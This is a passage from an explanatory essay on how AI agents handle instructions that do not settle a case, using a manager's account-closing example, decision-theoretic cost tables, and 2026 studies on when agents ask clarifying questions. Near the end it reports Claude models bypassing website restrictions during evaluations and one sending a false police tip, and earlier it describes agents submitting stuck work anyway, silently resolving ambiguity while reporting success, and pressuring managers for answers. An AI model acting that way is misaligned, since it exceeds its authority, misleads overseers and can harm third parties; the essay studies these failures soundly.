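Easterbrook's judge has a similar problem, because one side still loses when a court decides that a statute doesn't apply. But the judge can fall back on other law, while the agent may have nothing else to consult. So silence is a good reason for the agent not to use the manager's power irreversibly, but it doesn't always settle what the agent should do instead. The best course is usually the one that leaves the manager able to decide either way. In the three-step example, that means lifting the block and telling the manager.

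### What an answer does

The agent can also ask. By the earlier test, if the manager answers a question about the invoices in case A, they only report what they already meant, but answering one about the charity means making a decision. Telling the agent that decision creates communicated intent that didn't exist before.

This affects what the agent should include in its question. It can simply ask whether "mice" means animals or computer equipment. But a manager deciding about the charity needs information such as how much the food bank orders, who pays, who is liable if the food bank doesn't pay, and how soon it could open its own account. The manager may also choose an option the agent didn't list, such as transferring the account into the food bank's name.

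The manager's answer can't misreport what the manager meant that morning, because the manager had no intention about the charity then. It can still be a bad decision, but the manager will have made it, and an auditor can find it in the log. If the manager answers "Use your own judgement", the agent has authority to choose, and the manager is answerable for leaving the choice to the agent.

### The value of information

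Decision theorists have a standard rule for when a question is worth its cost, which Ronald Howard set out in 1966. Let *w* be what the giver wants and *a* an action. The value of finding out *w* is

min*ₐ* E[cost(*a*, *w*)] − E[min*ₐ* cost(*a*, *w*)]

The left term is the expected cost of the best action the agent can choose without knowing *w*. The right term is the expected cost if the agent learns *w* before it chooses. If the difference is greater than the cost of asking, the agent should ask.

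Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that "Order ten mice for the lab" means computer mice, and that a wrong order costs $200 to fix. An agent that guesses "computer mice" has an expected cost of 0.2 × $200 = $40. Asking first avoids this mistake, so the answer is worth up to $40.

This works because the giver already had one kind of mouse in mind. In case C there is no *w* to find out. The arithmetic would still work if *w* stood for whatever the manager *would* decide if asked. But the value of asking would then fall to zero as the agent's forecast approached certainty, and an agent following the rule would go ahead. That is right for the mice, since the agent almost certainly knows what the giver meant, but in the charity case the manager still hasn't decided, however confident the forecast. The rule also doesn't account for the chance that the manager will think of a better option than any the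 agent has considered.

### Ask, suspend or proceed

In an open case, costs still help the agent decide whether to interrupt the manager now or wait. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.3 chance that closing the charity's account is wrong, in the sense that a manager who knew the facts would decide against it. A wrong closure would lose the company $5,000 it could never recover. Interrupting the manager's meeting would cost $50. The agent could also suspend work on the account, leave it open and ask in its evening report. This is reversible, but costs $100 because the company must keep its old purchasing system running for another day.

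Closing the account has an expected cost of 0.3 × $5,000 = $1,500, so the agent should ask. The table shows what happens when the figures change.

| Change | Proceed | Ask now | Suspend | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,500 | $50 | $100 | Ask |
| The manager is in a delicate negotiation | $1,500 | $400 | $100 | Suspend |
| The supplier will reopen a closed account for $120 | $36 | $50 | $100 | Proceed |
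| The chance of being wrong is 0.5 per cent | $25 | $50 | $100 | Proceed |
| The manager is on a plane until tomorrow | $1,500 | Impossible | $100 | Suspend |
| The manager is on a plane, and the old system's contract renews tonight for $2,000 | $1,500 | Impossible | $2,000 | Proceed |

With the original loss of $5,000, closing the account without asking is cheaper only if the chance of being wrong is below 1 per cent.

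"Proceed" is the cheapest option in three rows, but it is more acceptable in some than in others. If the supplier will reopen the account for a small fee, the manager can still decide afterwards. When the chance of being wrong is 0.5 per cent, the agent would save $25 by permanently closing the account based on a forecast. It seems worth $25 to leave an irreversible decision with the manager, though an agent that handles thousands of trivial matters a day couldn't spend that much on each, and few managers would want it to.

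The case in the last row is the hardest, because waiting would commit the company to $2,000 that nobody has authorised either. The agent should look for somebody who can stand in for the manager. If nobody can, it has to make the choice itself, perhaps by following a company default, and report that it did.

The figures in the table also hold only if the manager's answer is always right. If one in twenty hurried answers led to the $5,000 loss, asking during the meeting would cost $50 + 0.05 × $5,000 = $300. If only one in a hundred evening answers did, suspending would cost $100 + 0.01 × $5,000 = $150. Waiting is then better, even though the manager is available.

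### Checking before acting

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He counts asking as part of this. An AI that doesn't know whether someone prefers apples or oranges should consider how much the choice matters to them, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. Like a well-meaning assistant, it may misjudge when to interrupt and still be aligned.

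These considerations correspond roughly to the loss, the probability and the burden of interruption in the calculation above. Someone who prefers oranges already does so before anyone asks, so an AI can try to guess that preference. But if the person has no preference yet, the AI's confidence in its guess is a poor reason not to ask.

Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, proposes that AI systems should "do what I mean and check". Such a system's main goal is to follow instructions as people meant them, and it confirms its understanding before doing anything elaborate. Herd compares it to a good employee. The first time she is asked for a report, she says which report she will prepare, where she will get the figures and when she will finish. She doesn't arrange a month's leave for her boss, even if she is sure he wants a holiday. If he asks her to set up a European division, she consults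 him before making commitments, because each plan would rule out others.

The employee confirms which report she will prepare to check what her boss meant. Consulting him about the European division gives him the chance to form a view about the plans, since he may not have one yet. An agent can do both in one message if it describes the consequences of its plan as well as its interpretation of the words.

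*Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, a later post by Herd, suggests that an AI should predict the likely outcomes of major requests before carrying them out. Herd doesn't treat this as foolproof, and the check may not catch a harm that the AI fails to predict. If the agent tells the manager that it will close 40 idle accounts but hasn't noticed that a food bank depends on one of them, the manager will probably say yes.

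### Deciding in advance what needs a question

An agent that checks everything would be slower than doing the work by hand. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, suggest that institutions authorise whole classes of action beforehand. They call such a class a *delegation envelope*. An action falls inside it if it satisfies four conditions:

1. it fits the task;
2. it rests on evidence that the agent may use;
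3. it follows a permitted method;
4. the agent has the authority to do it.

Inside the envelope the agent acts alone, at the boundary it asks, and outside it the agent refers the matter upwards or does nothing.

In one example, a vendor moves a meeting and an agent has to rebook an employee's trip. The agent may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It can put a temporary hold on such a fare and draft a message to the traveller. It should ask about an increase close to the limit, and it must not change an international trip without approval. A manager could similarly let an agent close any account with no orders from anyone for two years, and require it to ask about the rest.

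Armesto and Kolb also allow for doubt about the conditions by requiring the probability that an action meets all four to exceed a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action. Permission for each step may not be enough. For example, a company might let the same person draft some payments and approve others, but forbid anyone to approve a payment they drafted.

The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. Its best point for open cases is that more reasoning doesn't help if nobody has settled what the task is. An agent that spends an hour thinking about the charity may argue at greater length, but it gains no authority to decide. An envelope's wording can also be unclear, as when a flight between two American cities includes a change of planes in Toronto and may or may not count as domestic. The envelope reduces the number of questions only if its author has drawn the boundary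 where few cases fall, and an agent that can't tell which side a case is on should treat it as outside.

### When the giver can't be reached

Asking works only if somebody responds. *Problems with instruction-following* raises the question of what an AI should do if the person it answers to is missing or dead, and who should take over. If a group gives the instructions, its members may disagree. The post offers no good solutions. For an office agent, the practical remedy is to name a deputy before the task starts, which is much easier than finding one out of hours.

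An agent can also be tempted to treat silence as consent. Suppose it writes, "I'll close the food bank's account at five unless you object," and the manager is in a meeting until six. The agent may go ahead if the manager agreed beforehand that no reply means yes. Otherwise, the unread message gives it no authority it didn't already have. The message should name a fallback that the manager can reverse, such as "I'll leave it open until I hear from you."

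### How the agent puts the question

Since the manager's answer may depend on whether the agent mentions a food bank or an outsider using the company's name, it is safer to mention both in the same message:

> A food bank has been ordering through one of our old accounts, under our name. It has always paid, but we could be liable if it stopped paying. It would need about two months to open its own account. Do you want to close our account, keep it open or do something else? I'll leave it open until you reply.

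A reviewer can compare the message with the records, see whether the agent left anything out, and criticize its choice of facts. The wording still isn't neutral, because the agent had to decide which facts were worth mentioning.

An AI that can't continue without an instruction may also have a reason to press for one. Herd's post mentions that designers might need to include instructions against coercing the person in charge. Milder pressure is easier to imagine in an office, where an agent might send the same question every ten minutes until someone answers without thinking it through.

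### Experiments on asking for missing information

In 2026, several research teams tested how well AI agents ask questions during long tasks. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took complete instructions from three existing sets of tasks and removed important details, such as a document's purpose or a file's location. They ran agents on the incomplete instructions and kept 285 versions. The agents could ask questions of a simulated user, which was another language model that had the original instructions.

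One hundred of these tasks involved using software tools, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had solved the original version of each at least once in three attempts. It solved 47 per cent of the incomplete versions without asking and 78 per cent when it could ask. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked in 97 per cent of its attempts at these tasks and in 81 per cent of its attempts at a set of programming tasks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

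Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. Over 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions when told the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told the user was a busy executive. The questions to the executive were more useful on average, but the model completed less of the work. So agents respond to how disruptive a question would be, at least when they are told.

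In another result, more relevant to open texture, replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could cause more trouble than deleting it, because the agents often made a confident wrong assumption. The manager's words "we no longer use" could have the same effect, since they seem to give a criterion for every account.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents notice gaps that appear only once work has begun. They built 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five missing, ambiguous or contradictory details. One database task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". With complete information, the four models tested solved 86 to 91 per cent of database tasks and 67 to 85 per cent of programming tasks in at least one of three attempts. When the models had to ask for the missing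 details, the best result was about 40 per cent on database tasks and about 10 per cent on programming tasks.

Trinh and colleagues scored the questions with

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of questions that were relevant and *R* is the share of gaps that the agent resolved. An agent that resolves 80 per cent of the gaps but wastes 92 per cent of its questions scores only about 0.15. No model scored consistently well. OpenAI's models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often did notice, but in 45 per cent of one class of failures it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

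Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant ones, which improved both its questions and its ability to finish tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions about programming.

Both teams tested only whether agents could discover an existing answer. Pu and colleagues' simulated user had the missing details, and Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap without a single correct answer. The charity's account would not have qualified. To study open cases, an experimenter would need users who hadn't made up their minds, and would have to judge whether the agent gave them a fair basis for deciding. As of December 2026, the models in these studies are several generations old, so the failure rates may be out of date.

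### When to ask

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They took 84 incomplete tasks, prevented the agents from asking questions, and supplied the missing information at fixed points in more than 6,000 runs. The table gives the share of tool-using tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts.

| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
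|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the task | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Gulati and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after 10 per cent of the task, since about a quarter of the benefit remained at 30 per cent. The tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10 per cent often meant the first action or two. In a set of programming tasks, learning the goal after 90 per cent of the work still raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71. Timing had no clear effect in a set of simulated office tasks.

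In a separate test of 300 office sessions, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of its sessions, and its first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

An agent can't ask all its questions at the start, because it may not yet know what to ask about. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the database tasks but not explore the databases, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61 to 11 per cent. The manager's agent likewise couldn't have learned about the food bank from the instruction.

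But the agent could have looked through all the accounts before closing any. Reading the records changes nothing, so it could have found the open cases while every option was still available and put them in one message. This would also save money, because ten separate interruptions would cost $500, while suspending work on ten accounts until the evening might cost little more than suspending work on one, since the old system has to keep running anyway.

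### Cases that agents don't notice

None of this helps if the agent doesn't realise that a case is open. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes cases where a language model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the people who would ordinarily argue about it. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand.

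People and institutions also settle ambiguous terms, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to do so to be useful. But they think models differ in three ways: they are so cheap and available that any habit of interpretation spreads widely, people tend to treat their polished replies as final, and there is usually no identifiable author or procedure through which to challenge those replies. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

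In the manager's office, collapse might look like an ordinary success. The agent sorts every account, including the food bank's, into "used" or "unused" and reports that it has closed 40 unused accounts. The manager can't tell from this report that the agent made a decision about the food bank's account.

A third list, for accounts that fit neither description, would help because the agent could put the charity's account there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention that researchers who sort interview material into themes sometimes put awkward passages under "miscellaneous" and come back to them, and that these passages can show what is wrong with the categories.

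The agent still has to recognise which accounts belong there. It can try rewording the instruction to see whether the result changes, as it does for the charity's account. This test adapts a measure that Armesto and Kolb propose for the stability of delegation envelopes. It can fail if the agent doesn't think of the wording that matters. Asking several models might not help either, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that models may come to resolve ambiguous expressions in the same way.

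### Restrictions that agents ignore

An agent can also fail to stop when it is clear how an instruction applies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that its Claude models took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic attributed most of these actions to persistence, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

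These were mostly failures to respect a limit. If a website charges for data and the user hasn't authorised payment, the agent shouldn't find another way in, and it can know this without a theory of open texture. It could ask someone to pay the fee or lift the restriction, but until they do, it should comply with the restriction.

A Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, its instructions told it not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but didn't explicitly forbid it to submit forms. The instructions still didn't leave this case open, because nobody running the test would have had to think about whether the model could send invented evidence to the police, any more than the manager would about destroying the tax records. Search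 Engine Journal reports that, in Anthropic's view, the model seemed to be making up example content and not trying to deceive anyone. If so, it may have misunderstood what it was doing.
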